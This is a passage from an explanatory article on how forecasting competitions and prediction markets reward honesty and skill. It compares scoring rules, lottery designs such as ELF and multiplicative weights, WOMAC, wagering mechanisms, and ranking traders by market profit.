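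But in another of their simulations, with 100 forecasters and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some forecasters with slightly wrong estimates did so about 15% of the time. The size of the field matters because, as with the 100 coin-flip questions earlier, an honest perfect forecaster will almost certainly lose to the luckiest of several hundred rivals, and so has a chance only by gambling.

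*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the long-run claim is false in general, and that the best forecaster may hedge, moving their forecasts towards everyone else's, instead of exaggerating. In the paper's counterexample, one expert knows the true chance of every event, which is always either 10% or 90%. Everyone else knows nothing and reports about 50%. For any number of events from 32 up, the expert is more likely to win by saying 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%, than with any set of reports close to the truth.

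A rival who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. An expert who says 90% falls behind that rival if the less likely outcome happens on more than 30% of questions, while an expert who says 70% falls behind only if it happens on more than 40%. Hedging gives up some expected score to protect a lead. Monroe and colleagues compare it to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead.

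The expert gains very little by hedging. With 32 events, the honest expert would lose to the 50% forecaster about once in 1,200 contests, and hedging reduces that to about once in 180,000. Hedging hardly matters to an organiser who only wants to identify the best forecaster, but it is a serious problem for one who wants to use the forecasts, because the expert will say 70% when they know that the answer is 90%.

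The uninformed forecasters also have reasons to be dishonest. On a single question about an event with a 90% chance of happening, someone who knows nothing and honestly says 50% has a 10% chance of beating an expert who says 100%. Picking 0% or 100% at random raises their chance of winning to 30%, if a coin toss settles ties. Monroe and colleagues leave open what happens in longer contests when the expert and the others all play to win.

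They do find one situation in which almost complete honesty is the best strategy, a close contest between two forecasters where each is unsure what the other will report, luck plays a large part in the scores, and the chance of winning is between about 20% and 80%. Any one question then affects the total score much less than luck on the others does, so each small gain in score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Maximising that chance becomes nearly the same as maximising expected score, which requires honesty. Their upper bound on the distortion falls slowly as the contest gets longer, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

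A longer contest is also less likely to stay close. If one of the two is even slightly better, they will eventually build a lead, which gives them a reason to hedge and the other a reason to gamble. With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the highest score among the others, which luck will usually have helped to raise. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect exaggeration to persist among the leaders of real contests. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who don't know that they are far ahead or behind have less reason to adjust their forecasts. They also conjecture that, with enough questions, the best forecaster will still usually win despite these incentives.

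### Faults in forecasting sites, and which ones remain

Sempere and Lawsen also examined the rules of the forecasting sites Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which was run by a research centre at Georgetown University. They reported that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places at the time. Metaculus has since changed its prizes. Under a method it replaced in March 2024, a forecaster's share depended on the exponential of their total score. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm that made the score proper, so this method rewarded boldness much as the naive rule does.

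Metaculus now divides the money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring still rewards some risk, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If a forecaster expects 10 points per question, with a standard deviation of 40 from luck, then over 10 independent questions the square of the average total is 10,000 and the variance is 16,000 (ignoring the rule about negative totals). Such a forecaster might well gain by exaggerating. Over 400 questions, the figures are 16 million and 640,000, so accuracy matters far more than luck. Metaculus therefore describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

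#### Questions that close early

The most serious fault was in the score that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used. Both sites multiplied a forecaster's average daily Brier score by their participation rate, the share of the question's days on which they had a forecast standing. When a question closed early, the days before it closed became its entire life, and the forecasts from those days counted in full. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens after two weeks, and otherwise the question settles as No after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. If q is the true chance and f is that fraction, the best early report is

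q / (q + (1 − q)f)

which here comes to 74%. Metaculus's rule for early settlements avoids this.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the fault during the IARPA tournament, but that the other participants voted not to correct it. The evidence for superforecasters therefore comes partly from a score that could reward exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which moving a forecast from 60% to 75% improves this score by about 11%. They think the overall effect was probably small, and Good Judgment's reported lead over the other research teams was much larger, at 35% to 72%.

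The fault appears to remain on the public site, Good Judgment Open. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, still describes multiplying by the participation rate, with no mention of an adjustment for early closing. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its separate platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. CSET-Foretell eventually became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. Its archive ranks its 3,433 forecasters by relative Brier score.

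#### Skipping, copying and keeping quiet

Sites that rank people by their average Brier score encourage them to avoid uncertain questions. To protect an average of 0.16, someone would have to skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if they knew that chance exactly. Any forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen their average whatever happened.

Ranking people by total score creates the opposite temptation, to copy the crowd on every question. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months this way. At least one of the site's top ten had done worse than the crowd per question.

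Both remaining sites now rank contestants by their total relative scores, so avoiding hard questions no longer helps. Copying the crowd's forecast on Metaculus is harder than it used to be. The site stopped using its old points as the main score in late 2023, and it hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Copying still helps once that forecast appears, because the crowd is more accurate than most of its members and usually earns a positive peer score.

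Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to keep what they know to themselves. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that sharing was against their interest. Peer scores preserve this incentive, since a forecaster who explains a good forecast helps the people they have to beat. Good Judgment Open encourages sharing by asking anyone who wants to become a superforecaster for helpful comments and collegiality as well as accuracy.

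Changing the prize formula may not be enough if forecasters mainly want the prestige of a high rank. They can enter many contests and publicise only the ones that went well, so a failed gamble does little harm to their reputation. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but organisers might then have to offer more money to make up for the lost recognition.

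## Competition rules that reward honesty and still find the best forecaster

An organiser with a single prize can reward honesty by holding a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy for every belief unless it includes some element of chance. But a lottery makes the best forecaster harder to find, because it adds luck to a contest that already involves a lot of it. The proposed designs differ mainly in how much luck they add and how many questions they need to overcome it.

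### ELF: a lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues' basic design is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. Each of n forecasters states a probability for an event. Once the question settles, the organiser gives each of them a score between 0 and 1 under a proper rule, such as the quadratic score, and then draws the winner at random with these chances:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the other forecasters)

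Everyone starts with an equal chance of 1/n and gains or loses according to how their score compares with the average of the others. Each forecaster's score counts once in their own favour and against each of the n − 1 others with a weight of 1/(n − 1), so the adjustments add up to zero and the chances still add up to one. No chance can be negative, because nobody's score can be more than 1 below the average of the others.

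Honesty is the best strategy because a forecaster's report affects only their own score, and their chance of winning rises linearly with that score. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected score, so it also maximises their chance of winning.

The table shows the difference this makes in the contest between forecasters who believe 80% and 90%. It gives the first forecaster's chances under ELF with the quadratic score when the second reports 90%. The last two columns use the first forecaster's belief that the event has an 80% chance of happening.

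| First forecaster's report | ELF: chance if the event happens | ELF: chance if it doesn't | ELF: overall chance | Overall chance if the top score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 80% |

Exaggerating quadruples the chance of winning in an ordinary contest but slightly lowers it under ELF. ELF's incentive to be honest is weak, though, because saying 95% instead of 80% reduces a forecaster's chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

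Dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores would also produce chances of winning that add up to one, but it would reward dishonesty because the total depends on the outcome. In the same example, the two honest scores add up to 1.95 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so the same gain in score raises the chance of winning much more if it doesn't happen. The first forecaster would have a 52.5% chance of winning by honestly saying 80% and a 52.9% chance by saying 72%.

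ELF also removes the problem of forecasters who dislike risk, because there is only one prize and everyone wants the best chance of winning it. It doesn't matter if forecasters think their rivals know more than they do.

#### The limit of 2/n

ELF's great weakness is that it hardly favours the best forecaster. Even a forecaster who scores 1 when everyone else scores 0, the largest possible advantage, wins with a probability of only 1/n + 1/n = 2/n, or 2% in a field of 100.

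Asking more questions doesn't raise the limit on the best forecaster's chance of winning. With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning over all of them and draws one winner. This keeps honesty the best strategy even when the questions are closely related, but since each chance is at most 2/n, the average is too. In practice the best forecaster's advantage is much smaller. If a perfect forecaster competes against 99 rivals whose forecasts are all 30 percentage points away from the true probabilities, the perfect forecaster's expected score is only 0.09 higher than theirs, which gives the perfect forecaster a 1.09% chance of winning.

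ELF does give the most accurate forecaster a better chance than anyone else, and it may be hard to improve on when there is only one question. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that any honest contest which sometimes favours the better forecaster more strongly than ELF must favour the worse one in other cases. (The proof assumes that the contest treats forecasters alike and that chances change smoothly with reports.)

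#### Why the logarithmic score doesn't work

The formula works only for scores with a lower limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happened would score −4.6, which could make their chance of winning negative. Rescaling can't fit an unlimited range between 0 and 1. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about equal treatment and smoothness, no other honest contest can reliably favour the forecasters whom an unlimited scoring rule ranks as more accurate.

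Restricting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does, bounds the logarithmic score, so a site that does this could rescale it. But it would have to divide every score by about 6.9, which would shrink most of the score differences that reflect skill to almost nothing.

### I-ELF: one lottery for each question

Holding many lotteries reduces the role of luck. In the Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (I-ELF), the organiser runs a separate ELF lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. More accurate forecasters have a slightly better chance in each lottery, so with enough independent questions, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

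Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters regard the questions as unrelated, because improving their chance in any one lottery then improves their chance of the prize. This argument fails when the questions are related. An extra lottery win matters only when the contest is close, so a forecaster does best to report how likely the event is in a close contest, which is the same as its overall probability when the questions are unrelated.

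But suppose ten questions concern one election, and a forecaster's strongest rival expects one party to win everywhere. If that party does well, the rival is more likely to score too high to beat. The forecaster's reports therefore matter more if the party does badly, and leaning them towards that outcome improves the forecaster's chance of winning.

I-ELF is easy to run. A spreadsheet can do the calculations, and the organiser can rank everyone by the number of lotteries they have won. Questions can settle during the contest, but the organiser must wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing any winners.

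#### Why it needs so many questions

With n forecasters, however, even the best wins on average at most about 2 lotteries in every n. Frongillo and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one forecaster is always certain and right, and everyone else is always certain and wrong. In a field of 100, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster has won about two lotteries, but the luckiest of the 99 others will usually have won four or more. After 1,000 questions, the perfect forecaster has about 20 wins and the luckiest of the others has about 17 or 18, so another forecaster could still finish first.

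The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to n × ln(n). Frongillo and colleagues also prove an upper limit. The winner will be within ε of the best forecaster's accuracy, except with probability δ, if the number of questions is at least

5(n − 1) × ln(4(n − 1)/δ) / ε²

For 100 forecasters, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to about 444,000 questions. An ordinary contest needs about 1,520 questions for the same guarantee if everyone happens to be honest. The college basketball tournament in Landgraf's Kaggle contest has only 67 games.

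The formula covers the worst case, so a typical contest would need fewer questions. But Frongillo and colleagues extend the lower limit beyond I-ELF to a class of contests that reward honesty, award one point at random for each question and treat forecasters alike.

### Approximate honesty with far fewer questions

Contests need far fewer questions if the organiser will accept reports that are very close to honest. Frongillo and colleagues found a suitable design in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between advisers on the basis of their records. Their main example is a standard method called multiplicative weights. The organiser adds up each forecaster's quadratic scores over the whole contest and then draws one winner, with chances in proportion to

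exp(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. If η were zero, everyone would have the same chance. As η rises, the draw depends more on the scores, until the top scorer is almost certain to win.

A small η keeps forecasters close to honest. In an ordinary contest, a tiny change in a total score can turn a loser into a winner, which makes gambling worthwhile. Here, one question can change a forecaster's total by at most 1, so if η is 0.0025, it multiplies their weight in the draw by at most about 1.0025. The exponential curve is almost straight over this range, so the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score, and forecasters who maximise their expected score also nearly maximise their chance of winning.

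Frongillo and colleagues prove that when η is below 0.25, forecasters should never report a probability more than 4η from what they believe. Any report further away gives a worse chance of winning than some closer report, whatever the other forecasters do. With η at 0.0025, reports should stay within one percentage point of beliefs.

The organiser can get much the same effect by adding random noise to everyone's total and giving the prize to the highest result. Frongillo and colleagues show that suitably chosen noise also keeps forecasters' reports close to their beliefs.

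#### Why about log(n)/ε² questions are enough

An ordinary contest among n honest forecasters needs a number of questions proportional to ln(n)/ε², where ε is the best forecaster's expected lead per question. Over m questions, that lead grows to εm. Luck changes each forecaster's total by an amount proportional to √m, and the luckiest of n rivals gains about √(m × ln(n)). The best forecaster's lead exceeds that gain once m is larger than about ln(n)/ε². Frongillo and colleagues prove that no contest design can reduce the number of questions by more than a constant factor, even if everyone is honest.

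The lottery adds a second source of luck. To be nearly sure of beating n rivals in the draw, a forecaster needs a lead of about ln(n)/η. If the organiser sets η in proportion to ε, a lead of εm reaches that size when m, the number of questions, is again about ln(n)/ε². The randomness that keeps forecasters honest therefore multiplies the number of questions needed by a constant that doesn't depend on how many forecasters take part.

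The constant in the proof is large, however. With η set to ε/40, the guarantee requires

200 × ln(2n/δ) / ε²

questions, or about 166,000 in the example with 100 forecasters. This is over 100 times as many as an honest contest needs. The advantage over I-ELF grows with the size of the field. For 1,000 forecasters, multiplicative weights needs about 212,000 questions, against 5.6 million for I-ELF.

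In a contest of ordinary length, the organiser has to give up either honesty or accuracy. If one forecaster finishes 10 points ahead of another over 100 questions, a large gap in skill, an η of 0.0025 makes the leader only 2.5% more likely to win than the other. Raising η to 0.05 makes the leader 65% more likely to win, but the guarantee then allows reports to differ from forecasters' beliefs by up to 20 percentage points. Real forecasters might stray much less than that, but they might still spend time studying their rivals instead of the questions, as Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge. A smaller η makes this less worthwhile.

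#### Related questions

These results all assume independent events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every event has the same chance of happening, either 25% or 75%, and nobody knows which. The right forecast for each event is 50%. But about a quarter or three quarters of the events will happen, so someone who always says 25% or someone who always says 75% will beat the perfect forecaster. Adding more questions doesn't help, because they all depend on the same unknown chance.

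Multiplicative weights still works if each event is strongly related to only a few others. When each group of strongly related events has at most b members, and outside events have very little influence on it, the number of questions the proof requires grows with b². For 100 forecasters, that number rises from about 387,000 when b is 1 to about 39 million when b is 10. The organiser must also reduce η in proportion to b, which makes the draw noisier.

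### WOMAC: scoring against the most accurate peers

With WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), Srinivasan and colleagues try to remove luck from the scores instead of using a lottery. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and does happen. A good forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, while a poor one who said 30% gets 0.49 and looks much better. If the organiser instead scores both forecasts against a good estimate of the true chance, such as 4%, the good forecaster's penalty is 0.0004 and the poor one's is 0.068.

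WOMAC builds this estimate from the other forecasters. To score one person on one question, the organiser:

1. sets aside that person's forecasts and that question's outcome;
2. finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the remaining questions, typically the top 5%;
3. averages their forecasts on the question;
4. squares the gap between this average and the person's own forecast.

The organiser repeats this for every person and question, and the person with the lowest total wins. Like proxy scores, WOMAC compares forecasters with a crowd, but it uses real outcomes to decide whose forecasts count, so scoring has to wait until the questions settle.

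#### What the tests found

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests. One was the 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. The other was IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, from which they kept 58 questions and 304 people who had answered at least half of them.

They chose 5 to 40 questions at random from a contest and scored everyone on them, once with WOMAC and once with the ordinary Brier score. They then checked which score better predicted people's Brier scores on 10 other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each number of questions.

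WOMAC was the better predictor in both contests, although the gain was smaller in the IARPA data. Its advantage shrank as the number of questions grew. Changing the share of top forecasters in the average made little difference, even when combined with the other test of reducing the 1,683 forecasters to as few as 100. WOMAC therefore looks useful for finding skilled forecasters in a contest of about 50 questions.

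#### What the proofs cover

The evidence that WOMAC rewards honesty is much weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if the organiser scores everyone against the true probabilities and everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters make independent errors, which are equally likely in either direction. When forecasts are scored against outcomes, which are always 0 or 1, the winning report is often extreme. The true probability usually lies between 0 and 1, and a forecaster's best guess of it is what they believe.

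They also prove that a more precise estimate of the truth gives the best forecaster a better chance of winning. But real organisers never know the true probabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under WOMAC itself, and WOMAC can't make honesty strictly best for every belief because it uses no lottery. The tests don't show whether people would be honest under WOMAC either, because the people in both contests expected ordinary scoring and had no reason to adapt to WOMAC.

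The main worry is that forecasters will try to predict what the best forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues think this unlikely, because accuracy on real outcomes decides who enters the average, and weak forecasters have little influence on that average. But like proxy scores, WOMAC penalises forecasters who know something the crowd they are compared with has missed.

### Paying everyone by relative score

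An organiser who doesn't need a single winner can avoid lotteries by paying everyone. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a scheme in 2004 in which each forecaster's payment is their own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero, so the organiser pays nothing overall. Honesty is the best strategy because a forecaster's report doesn't affect the average subtracted from their own score. ELF uses the same calculation to set each forecaster's chance of winning.

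Lambert and colleagues extended this in 2008 to let forecasters bet different amounts. In their weighted-score wagering mechanism, a forecaster's profit or loss is

stake × (own score − average score of everyone, weighted by their stakes)

If the two forecasters who put the probability at 80% and 90% each stake $10, the first loses $0.15 if the event happens and wins $0.85 if it doesn't. The second wins $0.15 if it happens and loses $0.85 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain $0.05 on average, so both are willing to bet.

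Nobody can lose more than they staked, and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that the payments add up to what people put in. If the organiser paid each person their own score instead, the payments would no longer equal the stakes. People could also earn more by entering under several names, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out.

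#### Problems with betting on relative scores

Forecasters who expect to do worse than average have no reason to bet, while those who expect to do better should bet as much as they can. The size of a stake is therefore a poor measure of how much better someone thinks they are.

Forecasters can also profit without knowing anything about the event. If others have staked equal amounts on 80% and 90%, someone who sees those reports can make a small but certain profit by reporting 85%. Their quadratic score will be 0.9775 if the event happens, against an average of 0.975 for the other two, and 0.2775 against 0.275 if it doesn't. Keeping reports secret until everyone has entered makes this harder.

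An honest report can stop being the most profitable one when other people's stakes carry information about the outcome. Suppose a forecaster stakes $10 and gives an event a 50% chance, but knows that rivals with inside information will stake $30 in total if it will happen and $10 if it won't. The forecaster's own stake forms part of the weighted average, so their profit depends on the rivals' share of all the money, which is 75% if the event happens and 50% if it doesn't. The forecaster's score therefore affects their profit more if the event happens, and their best report is 60%. This distortion shrinks as more people take part, and it disappears if everyone's stake is fixed.

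In July 2026, Luo, Pennock and Wang, in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), proposed a version that avoids this distortion. A forecaster's profit is now

stake × (own score − a baseline set by the others − c × stake)

where c is a constant that the organiser chooses. The forecaster's stake no longer affects the comparison with others, so honesty is the best strategy even if other people's stakes carry information. Large bets also become gradually less attractive. The best stake is the forecaster's expected advantage divided by 2c, or nothing if they expect to do worse than the others. If c is 0.01, someone who expects to beat the baseline by 0.04 stakes 2, and someone who expects to beat it by 0.01 stakes 0.5. Stakes therefore show how large an advantage people think they have.

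In exchange, the organiser accepts possible losses. With scores between 0 and 1, the loss on a question can't exceed 1/(4c), which is 25 in this example, however many people take part. Luo and colleagues designed the system to combine AI forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters that stake more. In their tests on small language models, it predicted about as well as methods that train on all the models centrally.

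#### Small prizes and late payments

Most organisers don't want to collect money from forecasters who do badly. They could instead divide a prize fund by ELF's formula, treating each person's chance of winning as their share of the money. Nobody would lose money, and honesty would still maximise the expected payment. But the prizes would be almost equal. If 100 people competed for $10,000, a perfect forecaster whose rivals all missed by 30 points would expect $109, and each rival would expect just under $100. ELF is poor at rewarding skill, as it is at picking a winner, because it limits each person's share to 2/n.

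Metaculus had a similar problem when it considered awarding prizes in proportion to each forecaster's total score. According to its *New tournament scoring trade offs decisions*, trials showed that everyone would get a very small share of the prize fund, and Metaculus wanted to give its best forecasters more.

Ignoring losses causes a different problem. The play-money prediction market Manifold explains in *Trading tournament payouts* that tournament traders can make losses but can't receive negative prizes, so they have a reason to make riskier, more concentrated bets.

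Even under a proper score, people who prefer earlier payments may misreport if one outcome would settle the question sooner than the other, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows. Someone who gives the earlier outcome a 50% chance, and who values an early payment 10% more than a late one, does best by reporting about 52%. The organiser can avoid this by paying on the same date whatever the outcome.

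### Which designs organisers use

The table compares the designs. The question counts come from the proofs and are for 100 forecasters, a shortfall in accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure.

| Design | Is honesty the best strategy? | Does the best forecaster win? | Questions for the guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Not in general | Usually, with enough questions and honest reports | 1,520 if everyone is honest | Rewards gambling and hedging |
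| ELF | Yes, even for related questions | Rarely: the chance is at most 2/n | No number is enough | The winner is almost random |
| I-ELF | Yes, if questions are independent | Yes, with enough questions | 444,000 | Needs more questions as the field grows |
| Multiplicative weights | Almost, if questions are independent | Yes, with enough questions | 166,000 | Nearly random in a short contest |
| WOMAC | Not proved | More often than under ordinary scoring, judging by past contests | No proved number | May penalise rare knowledge |
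| Payment by relative score | Yes, with fixed stakes | No single winner, but the organiser can rank people by score | 1,520 for the top-ranked person | Losers pay, or prizes are almost equal |

The last row assumes that forecasters care about the payment and not about their place in the ranking.

The table helps explain why organisers have stayed with ordinary contests. With 100 questions and 100 forecasters, the lotteries that guarantee honest or nearly honest reports would give the best forecaster little better than a 1-in-100 chance of winning. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no meaningful competition had used ELF or the online-learning design. They blame the randomness, since organisers want the same forecasts and outcomes to always produce the same winner. WOMAC meets that requirement, but its published tests only rescored finished contests.

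Relative scoring is the one idea in the table that organisers have widely adopted. Metaculus's peer score is Kilgour and Gerchak's calculation applied to the logarithmic score. But the site squares each total before dividing the prize money, which makes the top prizes larger but no longer strictly rewards honesty. Metaculus's *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* reports that under the previous system one person sometimes took more than 90% of the money, which discouraged others from taking part.

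Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which also allowed bots, still ranked forecasters and divided a $10,000 prize fund among them. The organisers based both the rankings and the prizes on everyone's forecasts as recorded on January 17. Using a single date means that people can win without updating their forecasts all year, but it does nothing to stop them exaggerating. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that forecasters in winner-take-all contests have reason to misreport even when they all know they share the same belief, because identical forecasts would not set any of them apart.

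## Finding skilled traders in prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market reveal something of what they believe when they buy and sell, so the organiser doesn't have to ask them for probabilities. Ranking traders by profit can work well in theory as a way to find skilled forecasters, because good forecasters should make money at the expense of bad ones. On real markets, though, most profitable accounts look no different from those of lucky gamblers.

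### Contracts, prices and profit

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys one for 40 cents makes 60 cents or loses 40. A trader who believes the event has probability p expects to make p − q dollars on each contract bought at a price of q dollars, so they should buy when p is higher than q and sell when it is lower. They would do neither when the two are equal, which is why people read the price as a probability.

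Traders can also sell before the question settles. Someone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 55 makes 15 cents whether or not the event happens, so this kind of profit comes from predicting other traders.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

A market that matches buyers with sellers works badly when few people are interested in a question. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solved this problem by turning a scoring rule into a market that works even with one trader. The market displays a current probability, and anyone can change it. Once the question settles, each person who changed it receives

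score of the new probability − score of the old probability

As with peer scores, the trader can't affect the amount subtracted, so under a proper rule they maximise their expected profit by moving the market to the probability they believe. With the logarithmic score, the profit is

b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b is a number that sets the size of the stakes. The table gives the results in dollars when b is 100, the market stands at 50% and the trader believes 70%.

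| New probability | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.2 | −22.3 | 6.1 |
| 70% (honest) | 33.6 | −51.1 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 47.0 | −91.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 58.8 | −160.9 | −7.1 |

Traders don't need to know that a scoring rule is involved. Hanson shows that the same payments come from an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to buy and sell. If traders have bought Y contracts on Yes and N on No, it sets the price of Yes at

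e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Buying 84.7 Yes contracts in a new market raises the price from 50 to 70 cents. Each contract costs slightly more than the one before, and together they cost $51.1. If the event happens, the contracts pay $84.7 and the trader makes a profit of $33.6. Otherwise the trader loses the $51.1. These are the same amounts as in the table.

The sponsor's costs are limited because each trader, in effect, pays off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last, however many people trade. If the market opens at 50%, that is at most b × ln 2, or $69.3 here.

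The Good Judgment Project compared Hanson's design with an ordinary market by randomly assigning people to one or the other for a season. Atanasov and colleagues report that prices had a Brier score of 0.211 in Hanson's design and 0.245 in the ordinary market. The advantage of Hanson's design seemed to come mostly from questions with few traders.

A trader's total profit under Hanson's rule measures how much they improved the market's logarithmic score, rather than how accurate they are. If two people both believe 70%, the first to trade expects to make $8.2, while the second finds the price already at 70% and has nothing to gain. The rule also guarantees honesty only from someone who trades once, because someone who plans to trade again might gain by misleading the others first.

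### When wealth measures skill

In other markets, what traders earn depends on how much they choose to bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, suppose that everyone uses the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. A trader who believes p when the price is q should bet this share of their wealth on Yes:

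(p − q) / (1 − q)

If p is lower than q, they should bet (q − p)/q of their wealth on No. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price then settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one thinks an event is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 60% likely. The price settles at 70 cents. The first trader bets a third of their money, $16.67, on Yes, and the second bets a seventh, $7.14, on No. If the event happens, the first has $57.14 and the second $42.86. If it doesn't, the first has $33.33 and the second $66.67.

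In general, the outcome multiplies a trader's wealth by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Bayes' law, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, uses the same factors. If an observer initially thought the two traders equally likely to have the right probability, then after seeing the event happen, the observer would give them chances of 57% and 43%, the same as their shares of the money.

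After many questions, the ratio between two traders' wealth depends only on their starting money and the difference between their total logarithmic scores. Wealth behaves like the weights in the multiplicative-weights lottery, which also grow exponentially with each forecaster's total score. The price becomes more accurate as money moves to better forecasters. Its total logarithmic score can be worse than a given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. With 100 traders who start with equal money, the difference is at most 4.6 points, however many questions they bet on.

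Kelly betting doesn't remove luck, however. Over 100 coin flips, a trader whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off has roughly a 15% chance of ending up richer than a perfect forecaster, about the same as the chance of beating that forecaster in a tournament with Brier scores.

Wealth is also a fair measure of skill only if everyone starts with the same amount, bets on the same questions and follows the same betting rule. Cautious traders often bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount with a belief between one's own and the market's. If both traders in the example bet half the Kelly amount, they end up with $53.57 and $46.43 when the event happens. The gap in their wealth is smaller than it would be under the full Kelly rule, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

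### Why profit misleads in practice

The largest markets today are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. Both use order books, in which traders deal with each other through lists of standing offers. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that more accurate forecasters don't always make more profit in such markets, even without fees or other trading costs. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and a forecaster believes it is 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster would still make an average of 10 cents on each contract they buy, because the true chance is above the price.

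Gu and colleagues split expected profit into parts that explain this. If the true chance is t and a forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, their expected profit before trading costs is

(q − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms measure how much more accurate the forecaster is than the market. The last term depends only on how much the forecaster disagrees with the market, and is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market will therefore make money by betting this way, but a less accurate one may too. In the example, the three terms are 0.01, −0.09 and 0.16, for a profit of 8 cents.

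Accurate forecasters can also lose money by betting badly. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster is more accurate overall than the market on an event with three possible outcomes. The forecaster bets everything on the outcome where they disagree most with the price, believing it has a 61% chance when the contract costs 10 cents. Its true chance is 5%, so the bet loses half their money on average. Some AI traders have lost money despite forecasting more accurately than the market.

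#### Money, speed and trading costs

Starting capital has a large effect on profit. In a market of Kelly bettors, someone who starts with $100 needs a lead of 4.6 in total logarithmic score to catch up with someone who starts with $10,000. If every question is a coin flip and the richer trader is always 10 percentage points off, a trader who always gives the correct 50% would need about 225 questions on average to catch up. Money is very unevenly spread on Polymarket, where the top 1% of wallets (trading accounts) make up 79.2% of financial participation, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Percentage returns correct for starting capital, but they make a lucky bet of $10 look as impressive as one of $10,000.

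Speed matters because the first person to react to news gets the best price. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that copied the trades of successful Polymarket wallets within five minutes. Thirteen of its 20 live purchases cost more than the original trader had paid, and fees took up to 3.7 cents per trade in ten representative trades of about $1. A forecaster with an advantage of only two or three cents per dollar could therefore lose money despite being right on average.

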